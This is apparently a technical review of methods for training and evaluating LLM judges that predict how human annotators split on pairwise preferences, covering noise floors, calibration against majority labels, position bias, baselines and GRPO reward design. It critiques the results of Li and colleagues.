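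Error bars should account for each annotator voting on many pairs. A common way to compute them is to redraw the test data at random many times and measure how much the score varies. With 5,000 ratings, Pandita and colleagues got a p-value of 0.019 for the difference in accuracy when they redrew raters separately for each conversation, but 0.045 when they redrew whole raters with all their ratings. The first p-value is too low because redrawing raters separately ignores that one unusual rater can affect every conversation.

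The judge should see every test pair in both orders. Swap consistency is the share of pairs for which it favors the same response both times. Li and colleagues also measure how much the judge's probabilities change with the order. Let q₁ be the judge's probability for B when B comes second, and q₂ its probability for A when A comes second. The two should add up to 1, so the symmetry deviation q₁ + q₂ − 1 is positive if the judge favors the second position. If q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.4, the deviation is 0.2.

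These measures can disagree. A judge that gives B 0.55 in one order and 0.95 in the other counts as consistent because it prefers B both times, even though its prediction depends heavily on position. Moving from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as inconsistent, but the change hardly matters. The average lean can also be small despite many reversals, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 12 judges, the verdict stayed the same after the swap in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. The judges chose whichever response came first in both orders 15.0% of the time, and whichever came second 4.2% of the time.

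*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias in 21 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied the votes for Li and colleagues. Flash gave one of the two positions about 62.5% of the wins, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost unbiased. If a model with Flash's bias votes on each pair in only one order, its votes will partly reflect position, so a judge whose predictions don't depend on order will appear to make errors.

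### The noise floor

The simplest score for a predicted split q is the squared error (q − p̂)², averaged over the test pairs. To see how much of it comes from the votes, we can write q − p̂ as (q − p*) − (p̂ − p*) and square it:

(q − p*)² − 2(q − p*)(p̂ − p*) + (p̂ − p*)².

The vote fraction equals p* on average, and the judge made its prediction without seeing these votes, so the middle term averages zero. The last term averages the variance of p̂. The expected squared error is therefore

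(q − p*)² + p*(1 − p*)/m.

The second part is the noise floor, which no judge can remove. It is largest for evenly divided pairs, where it is 0.083 with three votes and 0.025 with ten.

Since p* is unknown, the floor has to be estimated from the votes. The obvious estimate, p̂(1 − p̂)/m, is slightly too small, because p̂(1 − p̂) averages only (m − 1)/m times p*(1 − p*). Dividing by m − 1 instead of m corrects this. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, derived this correction for medical images that several doctors had labelled. The corrected error for each pair is

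(q − p̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1).

The corrected error is the squared error minus the estimated sampling variance of the vote share. It requires at least two votes per pair and can be negative. If seven of ten people prefer B and the judge predicts 0.6, the squared error is 0.010 and the correction is 0.023, so the corrected error is −0.013. Only the average over many pairs is meaningful.

Suppose a judge has a raw error of 0.040 on a test set with ten votes per pair, and p̂(1 − p̂) averages 0.144. The noise floor is 0.144/9 = 0.016, which leaves a corrected error of 0.024, so the judge's predictions are typically about 0.15 away from p*. The average p*(1 − p*) is 0.144 × 10/9 = 0.16, so a fraction from n human votes would have an expected error of 0.16/n. This equals 0.024 when n is about 7, so the judge estimates p* about as accurately as the votes of seven people would.

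Subtracting the floor doesn't change the difference between two judges tested on the same votes, but it changes the percentage improvement. If the first judge has a raw error of 0.040 and the second has 0.030, the second appears 25% better. After subtracting the floor, their errors are 0.024 and 0.014, so the second is 42% better. Li and colleagues compare their judges with ten votes per pair and report the raw error.

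KL divergence also has a noise floor. It is roughly 1/(2m) for pairs that are not close to unanimous, or 0.05 with ten votes, but there is no equally simple exact correction. With many votes per pair, one can instead split the votes in half and measure how much the halves differ. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) did this on ChaosNLI. The two halves, of 50 votes each, differed by 0.158 on average, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over the three labels. Predictions by GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, differed from the votes by about three times as much.

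### Calibration error and majority labels

Expected calibration error (ECE), also used in the ConfTuner results, groups similar predictions, such as all those from 0.6 to 0.7. It finds the gap between each group's mean prediction and the share of cases in which the event happened, then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) grouped a judge's predictions for 490 pairs this way. Where the judge's written probabilities for response A averaged 0.88, A won 76% of the time. Where its answer-token probabilities for A averaged 0.98, A won only 61% of the time.

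The result depends on what counts as the event. By convention it is the majority label, which causes trouble when people disagree. The table shows two invented judges on 1,000 pairs:

| Pairs | People who prefer B | Majority label | Accurate judge | Extreme judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 38% | 0 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 62% | 1 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
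| ECE against majority labels | | | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| ECE against vote shares | | | 0 | 0.23 |

The accurate judge predicts 0.62 when 62% of people prefer B. Since the majority prefers B on every such pair, the judge looks underconfident by 0.38 when ECE is measured against majority labels. The extreme judge looks almost perfectly calibrated because it predicts close to 1 on these pairs, even though it is badly wrong about people's preferences.

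Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They scored an "oracle" that reported the exact split of the 100 human votes on each item. Measured against majority labels, the oracle had the worst ECE, at 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary trained classifier and 0.03 for the same classifier after temperature scaling.

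Li and colleagues compute ECE and the Brier score against majority labels and leave out tied pairs. With ten votes and p* = 0.7, B has the majority on about 95% of untied pairs. On these pairs, a judge that predicts 0.95 would have a better expected Brier score (0.05) than one that predicts the correct 0.7 (0.11). Leaving out ties also removes many of the most evenly divided pairs, where a predicted split is most useful. Their squared error against the vote fraction avoids both problems, so it is the better measure of what they trained the judges to do.

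Pairs with a correct answer need a separate test against verified labels, because a judge that is rightly certain would look overconfident when compared with mistaken votes. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) finds that neither averaging the labels nor taking a majority vote generally removes this kind of bias.

### Scoring against the vote fractions

The squared error against p̂ is the Brier score applied to vote fractions. Scoring each vote separately and averaging gives (q − p̂)² + p̂(1 − p̂). The second term doesn't depend on the judge, so both methods rank judges in the same order. A test set with one vote per pair can therefore show which of two judges is better, but not how far either is from p*.

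The calibration check also needs only a small change. Within each group of predictions, the average prediction should match the average vote fraction instead of the share of majority wins. Chance inflates the measured gap in small groups. With 100 single votes in a group, even a perfectly calibrated judge typically has a gap of up to 0.04. Mimori and colleagues correct for this by squaring the gap and subtracting the variance of the group's vote fractions divided by one less than the number of pairs in the group.

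A further step is to split the squared error into three parts:

squared error = calibration error − resolution + variance of the vote fractions.

The calibration error here is the average squared gap between predictions and vote fractions within the groups. Resolution measures how far the groups' average vote fractions lie from the overall average, so it is high when the judge separates pairs that people judge differently. The formula is exact if all predictions in a group are equal. For the earlier example in which half of the pairs have p* = 0.9 and half have p* = 0.5, and ignoring vote noise, it gives:

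| Judge's reports | Calibration error | Resolution | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every pair | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

The second judge is miscalibrated but far more useful than the first, and a simple correction to its output could fix the miscalibration. No such correction can help the first judge, because its reports contain no information about which pairs are lopsided. Label smoothing had a similar limit in Kohli's study, where it cut calibration error from 0.033 to 0.012 but left resolution almost unchanged.

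The first judge is also perfectly calibrated only because its errors in opposite directions cancel out. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for forecasts in general in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. Another judge might overestimate agreement about poems and underestimate it about code, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison for each type of prompt.

### Controls that a fine-tuned judge should beat

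A low error doesn't show that fine-tuning was worthwhile, because very simple methods may do as well. The simplest is to predict the same number every time, and the best number is 0.5 when the test set contains both orders of every pair. If all the vote fractions lie between 0.3 and 0.7, the squared error of this constant is at most 0.04, so a judge with an error of 0.05 predicts the split worse than the constant does. Predicting 0.6 for the longer response is a slightly harder baseline to beat, since people chose the longer response in 60.2% of the comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*.

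A stronger control applies temperature scaling to the untrained judge. With two answers, this means dividing the difference between the token scores, d, by the fitted number T:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

A temperature T above 1 moves every prediction towards 0.5. With T = 3, for example, 0.99 becomes 0.82. Changing T never changes the predicted winner or the order of the pairs from the strongest preference for A to the strongest for B. Because T is the only number to fit, a modest set of validation pairs is enough.

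How well a classifier's predictions match the votes depends on the labels used to fit its temperature. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) trained three language classifiers, with 66 to 340 million parameters, for each of the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, and three image classifiers. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to human vote distributions, then tested both against the votes on items used for neither fit. The temperature fitted to votes gave more accurate predictions in all nine cases. Compared with the single-label temperature, it reduced the squared error, summed over the labels, by 0.045 to 0.134 for language but only by 0.002 to 0.003 for images, where people disagreed less. For BERT-base on SNLI, the error fell from 0.206 to 0.156. For language, the temperature fitted to votes was roughly two to three and a half times the one fitted to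 single labels.

These results show that a temperature fitted to winners leaves predictions too extreme. They don't show that fine-tuning is necessary, since Dogah's better method is still temperature scaling. The language models were also small, and those tested on MNLI were right only 50% to 53% of the time. Baan and colleagues provide stronger evidence that temperature scaling has limits. In their experiment, it nearly eliminated ECE against majority labels but reduced the average distance from the human split only from 0.26 to 0.22. It produced fewer very large errors, but also fewer predictions that were almost exactly right. A fair control for a fine-tuned judge is temperature scaling fitted to vote fractions.

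The third control is to run the untrained judge in both orders and average its two probabilities for B, which are q₁ and 1 − q₂. With q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.4, the average is 0.7. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) explains why this works for graded verdicts. A preference for one response moves with that response when the order changes, while a position bias stays with the position, so combining the two orders can separate them. The squared error of the average is also never higher than the mean of the two separate predictions' squared errors.

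*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that position adds a constant to the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). Under that assumption, the log-odds should be averaged. The choice matters for extreme predictions. If the judge gives B a probability of 0.99 in one order and 0.5 in the other, averaging the probabilities gives 0.75, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.91. Validation pairs can show which method fits the votes better.

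Averaging over both orders takes two passes per judgment, so a fine-tuned judge that matches it in one pass is still an improvement. The strictest control combines averaging with temperature scaling. Li and colleagues use temperature scaling as a baseline, but they don't test a constant prediction or an average over both orders.

### What a prediction of 0.5 can mean

Even if a judge passes all these tests, its predictions can be ambiguous. A prediction of 0.5 could mean that half of the population firmly prefers each response, or that the responses are equally good and people choose at random. It could also mean that the judge can't predict how people would vote.

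Forced choices can't distinguish the first two cases. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that the same split between A and B is compatible with any share of people who would call the pair a tie, from zero to almost everybody. Li and colleagues made Gemini choose a letter, so their judges can't learn the difference. If annotators can vote for a tie, a judge can predict three probabilities instead of one.

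The distinction between equally good responses and divided opinions matters because a developer can pick either of two equally good responses, but may need to ask users what they want when annotators are divided. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Reward models that gave each response a single score scored divided pairs much like pairs on which people agreed, even after training on every individual vote. The researchers got better results when the model predicted a distribution of scores for each response.

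The third case concerns the judge's ignorance of p*, called epistemic uncertainty, which more votes reduce. They don't reduce disagreement among people, which is often called aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose one judge knows that p* is 0.5, while another thinks that p* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Both should report 0.5. If one random person then votes for B, the first judge should stay at 0.5, but the second should now consider 0.9 nine times as likely as 0.1 and move to 0.82. A single number can't show which judge made the prediction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures only the disagreement among people, and that representing the judge's own uncertainty might require a distribution over possible values of p*.

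Asking the judge how confident it is may not show how accurate its predictions are. Lail had GPT-5.6 Terra predict how 500 three-sided dice would fall, using descriptions that varied in how informative they were. With no information, its stated confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100. When the description hinted that a die was weighted, confidence fell to 0.4, although the predictions were about as inaccurate as with no information. With the most informative descriptions, the predictions were almost perfect, but confidence averaged 14.8.

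Lail's alternative is a small statistical model that uses votes the developer already has to estimate how much to trust each prediction. On ChaosNLI, using the judge's estimated ignorance to choose which items get another vote removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when using total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest votes removed almost as much, 14.3. By the model's estimates, the judge was about equally trustworthy on all of these items, so the experiment barely tested whether the model can identify the items on which a judge is unreliable.

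A judge trained to write fractions may already contain some of this information. With the token-level loss and ten votes per pair, the best-fitting judge gives each number string the probability that it will be the label. If the judge has no uncertainty about p* and its value is 0.7, the variance of these numbers is 0.021. If the judge gives equal odds to p* being 0.9 or 0.5, the average is still 0.7, but the variance is 0.057. The extra 0.036 comes from the judge's uncertainty about p*. This follows from the form of the loss, but Li and colleagues did not test it. The method can't work with single votes, because the variance of a label that is always 0 or 1 depends only on its average.

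A more practical method is to compute the corrected squared error separately for different topics and types of prompt. If it is 0.01 for recipes and 0.06 for legal questions, a prediction of 0.5 is much more likely to reflect the judge's inability to predict the votes on a legal question than on a recipe, though this comparison can't show the reason for the prediction on any single pair.

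## What the trained judges have achieved

Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B as judges that write vote fractions, and tested them on 1,000 other JudgeLM pairs. Each test pair has ten votes from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which played the same personas as in the training data. The test therefore measures how well a judge has learned the preferences of Gemini's simulated population.

### Predicting Gemini's votes

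For comparison, Li and colleagues ran the same two models without fine-tuning. They asked each model for a written probability, with and without reasoning, counted its verdicts over repeated samples, and read its answer-token probabilities. Asking for reasoning or counting repeated verdicts improved on simply asking for a number, but the errors stayed high. Temperature scaling was a much stronger baseline:

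| Starting model | Method | Squared error | Typical distance from Gemini's p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.24 to 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 0.0972 | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Temperature scaling | 0.1173 | 0.30 to 0.34 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SFT | 0.1143 | 0.30 to 0.34 |

The last column is the square root of the squared error. The higher figure includes all of the squared error, as if it all came from the judge, while the lower one leaves out 0.025 of it, the largest noise floor that ten votes can produce.

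On Qwen, SFT's mean squared error was 0.003 lower than temperature scaling's, which may be due to chance. If the difference between the two methods' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.1 across pairs, its average over 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 0.003. On Gemma, temperature scaling's mean squared error was 0.013 lower than SFT's, and its calibration error and Brier score were also lower, although Li and colleagues computed those two against majority labels.

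Fine-tuning improved the choice of winner. The fine-tuned Qwen judge agreed with the majority of Gemini's votes on 82.6% of the pairs, compared with 74.0% for temperature scaling and about 76% for contextual calibration, the best baseline on this measure. Contextual calibration estimates a model's bias from an input without content and then removes it. The fine-tuned Gemma judge also agreed with the majority more often than temperature scaling did.

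A judge can get better at picking winners while getting worse at predicting splits. If p* is 0.6, a prediction of 0.45 gives the wrong winner but has a squared error of only 0.02, while a prediction of 0.95 gives the right winner but has a squared error of 0.12. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted winner, so it can reduce squared error without changing agreement.

A developer could combine the two methods by shrinking the fine-tuned judge's written number q towards 0.5:

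q′ = 0.5 + s(q − 0.5),

where s is a single number fitted to the vote fractions of some validation pairs. With s = 0.7, for example, a written 0.9 becomes 0.78. Li and colleagues tested fine-tuning and temperature scaling only separately, so the size of the gain is unknown.

If Li and colleagues fitted the baseline's temperature to majority labels, fitting it to vote fractions instead could strengthen the baseline. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the miscalibration from majority labels grows with annotator disagreement.

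Both fine-tuned judges are still far from accurate. Under the most favorable assumption, that Gemini's votes split evenly on every test pair, the Gemma judge would estimate p* only as well as 3.5 random Gemini votes, and the Qwen judge as well as 2.8. If p*(1 − p*) averages 0.15 instead, the figures fall to 1.8 and 1.5. Asking Gemini for two or three votes might therefore estimate its split better, though it would cost more per judgment.

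Li and colleagues' best Gemma judge, trained by reinforcement learning, reached a prediction error of 0.0764 and beat temperature scaling. Supervised fine-tuning alone, which trains judges to copy vote fractions as text, did worse than temperature scaling on one model and barely better on the other. Their conclusion that fine-tuning drastically reduces the error therefore doesn't hold for judges trained only this way.

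### Position bias

Li and colleagues then ran every judge on both orders of each pair. The table shows swap consistency (higher is better) and the average size of the symmetry deviation (lower is better).

| Method | Gemma, consistency | Gemma, deviation | Qwen, consistency | Qwen, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted for a number | 0.730 | 0.224 | 0.496 | 0.346 |
| Prompted for reasoning and a number | 0.809 | 0.171 | 0.640 | 0.312 |
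| Answer-token probability | 0.796 | 0.191 | 0.653 | 0.339 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.796 | 0.124 | 0.649 | 0.195 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.702 | 0.320 | 0.742 | 0.247 |
| SFT | 0.838 | 0.188 | 0.828 | 0.183 |
| SFT with reasoning | 0.780 | 0.229 | 0.834 | 0.165 |

SFT made Qwen's preferences much less dependent on the order of the responses. When Li and colleagues prompted the untrained model for a number, it preferred the same response in both orders on only half of the pairs, and it tended to favor whichever response came second. After SFT, it preferred the same response in both orders on 83% of pairs, and the deviations centered near zero. A likely reason is that the training data included swapped copies.

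The judge is still inconsistent on individual pairs. A deviation of 0.183 means that its probability for B typically changes by 18 percentage points when the order is reversed. Li and colleagues' claim that their fine-tuning nearly eliminates position bias doesn't fit the SFT judges. Their evidence for it is a Qwen judge trained by reinforcement learning, whose deviation was 0.096.

Temperature scaling had a smaller deviation than SFT on Gemma, partly because moving every prediction towards 0.5 automatically shrinks the deviation. A judge that always predicts 0.5 would have no deviation. Temperature scaling did not make the untrained judge's choices more stable, as the consistency column shows.

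Averaging predictions over both orders would reduce error more than fine-tuning did on Qwen. It lowers the mean squared error by a quarter of the average squared deviation between the two orders' predictions. For the SFT judge, that reduction is at least 0.183²/4, or 0.008, assuming the error Li and colleagues report is typical of both orders. SFT beat temperature scaling by only 0.003, and averaging would lower temperature scaling's error by at least 0.010, so the ranking of the two methods could easily change.

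On Gemma, training on rationales seems to have made position bias worse. The SFT judge with reasoning was consistent on 78.0% of pairs, compared with 80.9% for the untrained judge that also reasoned first. That difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, but the deviation also rose, from 0.171 to 0.229. On Qwen, however, the judge trained on rationales had the least position bias of all the methods in the table.

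One possible explanation is that a judge's probability depends on the argument it has just written. If changing the order of the responses leads the judge to argue for the other one, its probability can shift to favor that response. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* supports part of this explanation. In its experiments on decision tasks, overconfidence in the reasoning carried over to the token that states the decision. The experiments did not test whether the order of two responses changes the reasoning.

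### Agreement with human majorities

The first comparison with people uses the PandaLM test set, which has three expert votes per pair. Li and colleagues treated the majority vote as the correct answer. They compared their judges, which they had trained only on Gemini's votes, with previously reported results for two OpenAI models and two specialized judges.

| Judge | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
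| GPT-3.5 | 0.630 | 0.582 |
| GPT-4 | 0.665 | 0.618 |
| PandaLM-7B | 0.593 | 0.546 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Gemma, SFT | 0.686 | 0.500 |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 0.725 | 0.627 |
| Qwen, SFT | 0.703 | 0.495 |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 0.719 | 0.642 |

All four SFT judges agreed with the human majority more often than GPT-4 did, but the two without reasoning had lower F1 scores than any of the older judges. For each outcome, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it predicts that outcome with the share of actual cases it finds. Li and colleagues average it over three outcomes, a win for A, a win for B and a tie, so ties count for a third of the score however rare they are. A judge that never correctly predicts a tie can't score above 0.67, even if it is perfect on every other pair.

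The judges' low F1 scores without reasoning probably come from ties. If the Qwen judge got no ties right, its F1 score of 0.495 corresponds to an average of 0.74 on the other two outcomes, which fits its agreement of 70%. A judge that predicts preference splits should have an advantage on ties, since it can output "0.5" when people are divided. With reasoning, the judges' F1 scores rose by 0.13 to 0.15, so they apparently recognized more of the ties.

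The comparison doesn't include Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 without fine-tuning, so the results can't show how much fine-tuning contributed. The only untrained judges are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are both older, so some of the advantage over GPT-4 may come from the starting models.

Li and colleagues also emphasize data efficiency, because their SFT judges trained on 5,000 pairs, while JudgeLM-7B trained on 100,000. But Gemini voted ten times on each of the 5,000 pairs, for a total of 50,000 votes. The saving in labels is therefore much smaller than the 20-fold saving in prompts and responses.

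Many of the test pairs may also be easy. The printed examples come from small, early models such as OPT-7B and BLOOM-7B. In one, the task is to predict the star rating of a lukewarm restaurant review. Response A predicts five stars and response B predicts three. The Qwen judge with reasoning gave B a probability of 1.0, but the untrained model had already given it 0.95. Choosing between two strong modern responses may depend much more on taste, and neither JudgeLM nor PandaLM tests that.

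There is no evidence of how accurate the SFT judges are on questions with a verifiable answer. Li and colleagues ran JudgeBench, a benchmark of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, only on the judges trained by reinforcement learning. Those judges were right on 46.6% of the pairs with Gemma and 44.9% with Qwen. The comparison again omits the untrained Gemma and Qwen models, so it can't show whether training raised or lowered accuracy, although Li and colleagues conclude that training did not compromise performance on objective tasks.

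### Predicting a win rate

Developers often use judges to estimate how often people prefer one model's responses to another's. Li and colleagues tested this use of judges on 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. The responses came from Gemma 1.0 and Gemma 1.1, two versions of a Google model described in *Gemma* (2024). All the judges started from Qwen, to make them less likely to favor responses from their own model family.

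People preferred Gemma 1.0 in 43.4% of the comparisons. Li and colleagues' six automated estimates ranged from 30.8% to 74.0%. They report that the fine-tuned judges came closer to the human figure than the untrained ones. The best estimate was 36.6%, an error of 6.8 percentage points. The worst had an error of 30.5 points and put the wrong model ahead.

Identifying the better model is useful, but the best judge's error of 6.8 points is too large to be chance. With 900 votes, the human win rate has a standard error of at most 1.7 points, so the judge's estimate was about four standard errors away from it. A judge that answered 0.5 on every pair would have had a slightly smaller error, 6.6 points, although it could not have identified the better model.

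The human win rate also depends on how ties are counted, which Li and colleagues don't explain. Ties are common in such comparisons. *Gemma* reports that 18.4% of verdicts were ties when people compared how well Gemma 1.0 7B and a Mistral model followed instructions. If ties were as common here, counting each one as half a win instead of no win would raise the human win rate by about 9 points.

Even if a judge predicted the overall win rate accurately, it could still be wrong about individual pairs. Suppose people prefer B by nine votes to one on half of the pairs, and A by the same margin on the other half. A judge that gets every pair backwards still predicts the correct win rate of 50%.

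### What the sample outputs show

For the four JudgeLM pairs shown earlier, Li and colleagues also print the prediction of an untrained judge that reasoned first:

| Question | Vote fraction | Untrained | SFT with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku about spring | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Aspects of polytopes | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| What is an anemone? | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Rash on the neck | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

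The mean squared error over the four pairs is 0.096 for the untrained judges and 0.113 for the trained ones. Always predicting 0.5 would also give an error of 0.113. Four selected pairs can't establish which method is better, but they show how far off individual predictions can be when the average results look reasonable.

Random variation in the votes doesn't explain the rash example. If Gemini's p* were 0.9, B would get five or fewer of ten votes only about once in 600 attempts. Training replaced a large error in favor of A with an error of similar size in favor of B.

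An example from PandaLM shows why a single recorded label can't test how well judges predict a split vote. The task is to correct two sentences about finishing a marathon. Both responses fix the main errors and differ mostly in small choices such as "effect" or "impact". The Gemma judge trained on rationales gave response B a 0.60 probability of being better, while two judges trained by reinforcement learning gave it 0.98 and 1.00. The recorded human label is only that B is better, so all three judges get full credit despite their very different predictions about how people divide. The 0.60 was the best prediction if the experts voted two to one, but it may have been the worst if they were unanimous.

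### The missing comparison with human splits

Li and colleagues compared predicted splits with Gemini's votes. They tested predictions against human preferences only through majority labels and one overall win rate, never against the split among a pair's human annotators. The study therefore can't show that a judge trained to write fractions predicts human disagreement, which is the purpose of the method. The better evidence on human splits comes from judges whose answer-token probabilities are trained on human votes.

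PandaLM's data is already enough for a first test, because the corrected squared error from the previous section works with three votes per pair. The correction is 0.11 for a two-to-one vote and zero for a unanimous one. Averaging the corrected errors over 1,000 pairs should give a usable estimate of how far the judges are from p*.

### Newer models

Both starting models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. By March 2025, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 a Chatbot Arena rating of 1338, compared with 1220 for Gemma 2 at the same size. With that difference, Gemma 3 would win about 66% of direct comparisons. However, the ratings measure how well the models answer questions, not how well they judge answers.

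A stronger starting model may benefit less from fine-tuning. Of the two models in the study, Gemma was the better judge before training, and SFT did worse than temperature scaling only on Gemma. With only two models, this could easily be a coincidence. There appears to be no published replication on newer models.

The closest recent use is *AutoEval Scores*, a system from Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena. The system rates a new model by collecting its responses to existing prompts and scoring each one with a reward model. It converts the scores of two responses into a probability for B, using the formula given earlier for answer-token probabilities, then counts this probability as a soft vote and combines it with people's votes on other models. Arena trained the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested the system on models released later. The estimated scores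 had a rank correlation above 0.98 with scores from live voting, and most fell well within the live scores' confidence intervals.

This is much stronger evidence for predicting overall rankings than the single comparison between two Gemma versions. It isn't a replication, because the reward model outputs a score for each response instead of writing a vote fraction. Errors on individual pairs can also cancel out in a ranking, just as they can in a win rate, so the result doesn't show how closely each soft vote matches the split among people.

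## Splitting a fixed budget between more pairs and more votes

A budget of 50,000 votes can label 5,000 pairs ten times each or 50,000 pairs once. Li and colleagues trained their SFT judges on the 5,000 pairs. They used reinforcement learning for the 50,000 single votes, because a judge that learns single votes as text ends up writing only "0.0" and "1.0". In reinforcement learning, the judge produces its own answers and training makes the answers with high rewards more likely. The judges trained on single votes did better, and Li and colleagues concluded that a greater variety of prompts helps more than cleaner labels. However, the two groups of judges differed in much more than the number of votes per pair.

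### A reward that needs only one vote

The judge writes its reasoning and then a probability p that B is better. If the pair's single vote is y (1 for B, 0 for A), the reward is

1 − (p − y)².

This is the Brier score turned into a reward. An answer without a readable number gets 0.

As shown earlier, the expected squared error is (p − p*)² + p*(1 − p*), so the expected reward is

1 − p*(1 − p*) − (p − p*)².

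Only the last term depends on the judge's prediction, and it is zero when p = p*. If p* is 0.7, predicting 0.7 scores best on average over many similar pairs, even though no single vote equals 0.7.

As with the ConfTuner loss, varying the number between attempts lowers the expected reward, so the best judge writes p* every time.

Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, which is ln p for a vote for B and ln(1 − p) for a vote for A. The slope of its expected value is p*/p − (1 − p*)/(1 − p), which is zero at p = p*, so the best answer is still p*. The penalties for confident mistakes are much larger, though, and Li and colleagues keep them finite by limiting p to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. If the vote goes to A, a prediction of 1.0 gets −6.9 and a prediction of 0.7 gets −1.2, compared with 0 and 0.51 under the Brier reward.

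### How GRPO updates the judge

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. One step works like this:

1. The judge reads a pair and writes 32 answers, sampled at random, so their reasoning and numbers differ.
2. A program extracts the number from each answer and computes its reward from the pair's vote.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the 32 answers from each reward. The result is the answer's advantage.
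4. An update makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Two limits keep the judge from changing too quickly. Within an update, moving an answer's probability more than about 20% in the favored direction brings no further gain, and a small penalty discourages the judge from drifting from the starting model.

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This seems harmless, but it changes which number the judge learns to write. Take a group of three answers, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, for a pair with p* = 0.7 and the Brier reward:

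| Number written | Advantage if the vote is for B | Advantage if the vote is for A | Average advantage | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.013 | −0.59 |
| 0.7 | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.22 |
| 0.9 | +0.107 | −0.293 | −0.013 | +0.36 |

The average advantage should be highest for 0.7, and it is without the division, but the division makes it highest for 0.9. When the judge leans towards B, a vote for A spreads the rewards further apart than a vote for B does. Those larger differences should stop the judge from becoming overconfident, but the division shrinks them to the same size as those from a vote for B. The more common vote then has the greater total effect on training, and the judge's predictions drift towards 0 or 1.

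Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed this with the logarithmic reward. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed predictions to 0.01 or 0.99, the lowest and highest values available. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, with one yes-or-no result per example. Removing the division cut the expected calibration error from 0.292 to 0.036 and barely changed accuracy, which was 67% with the division and 68% without it. Their calculations show the same bias for the Brier reward.

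Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for both rewards in *AlphaBet* by training a model to forecast real events. Leaving out the division improved the probability scores but made no significant difference to accuracy. The division mostly harmed calibration, so a developer who checks only how often the judge picks the winner won't notice the harm.

Li and colleagues cite the original version of GRPO and don't mention removing the division. If they kept it, their results may understate what single votes can achieve. They made only one pass through the data, which may have limited the drift, whereas Bereket and Leskovec made 16 passes in the gene experiment.

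### The equal-budget results

All of these judges saw the same number of votes, and the same 1,000 test pairs with ten Gemini votes each:

| Model | Training | Squared error | Agreement with majority | Swap consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT, 5,000 pairs | 0.0972 | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT with reasoning, 5,000 pairs | 0.1033 | 82.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Brier reward, 50,000 pairs | 0.0764 | 87.1% | 89.3% |
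| Gemma-2-9B | Log reward, 50,000 pairs | 0.0934 | 85.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SFT, 5,000 pairs | 0.1143 | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SFT with reasoning, 5,000 pairs | 0.1033 | 81.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Brier reward, 50,000 pairs | 0.0893 | 85.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Log reward, 50,000 pairs | 0.1192 | 82.4% | 87.3% |

Judges trained with the Brier reward did best on every measure for both models. Their squared error was lower than that of plain SFT by 0.021 on Gemma and 0.025 on Qwen, and both differences are too large to be chance on 1,000 pairs. These judges also beat temperature scaling on both models, which SFT did not.

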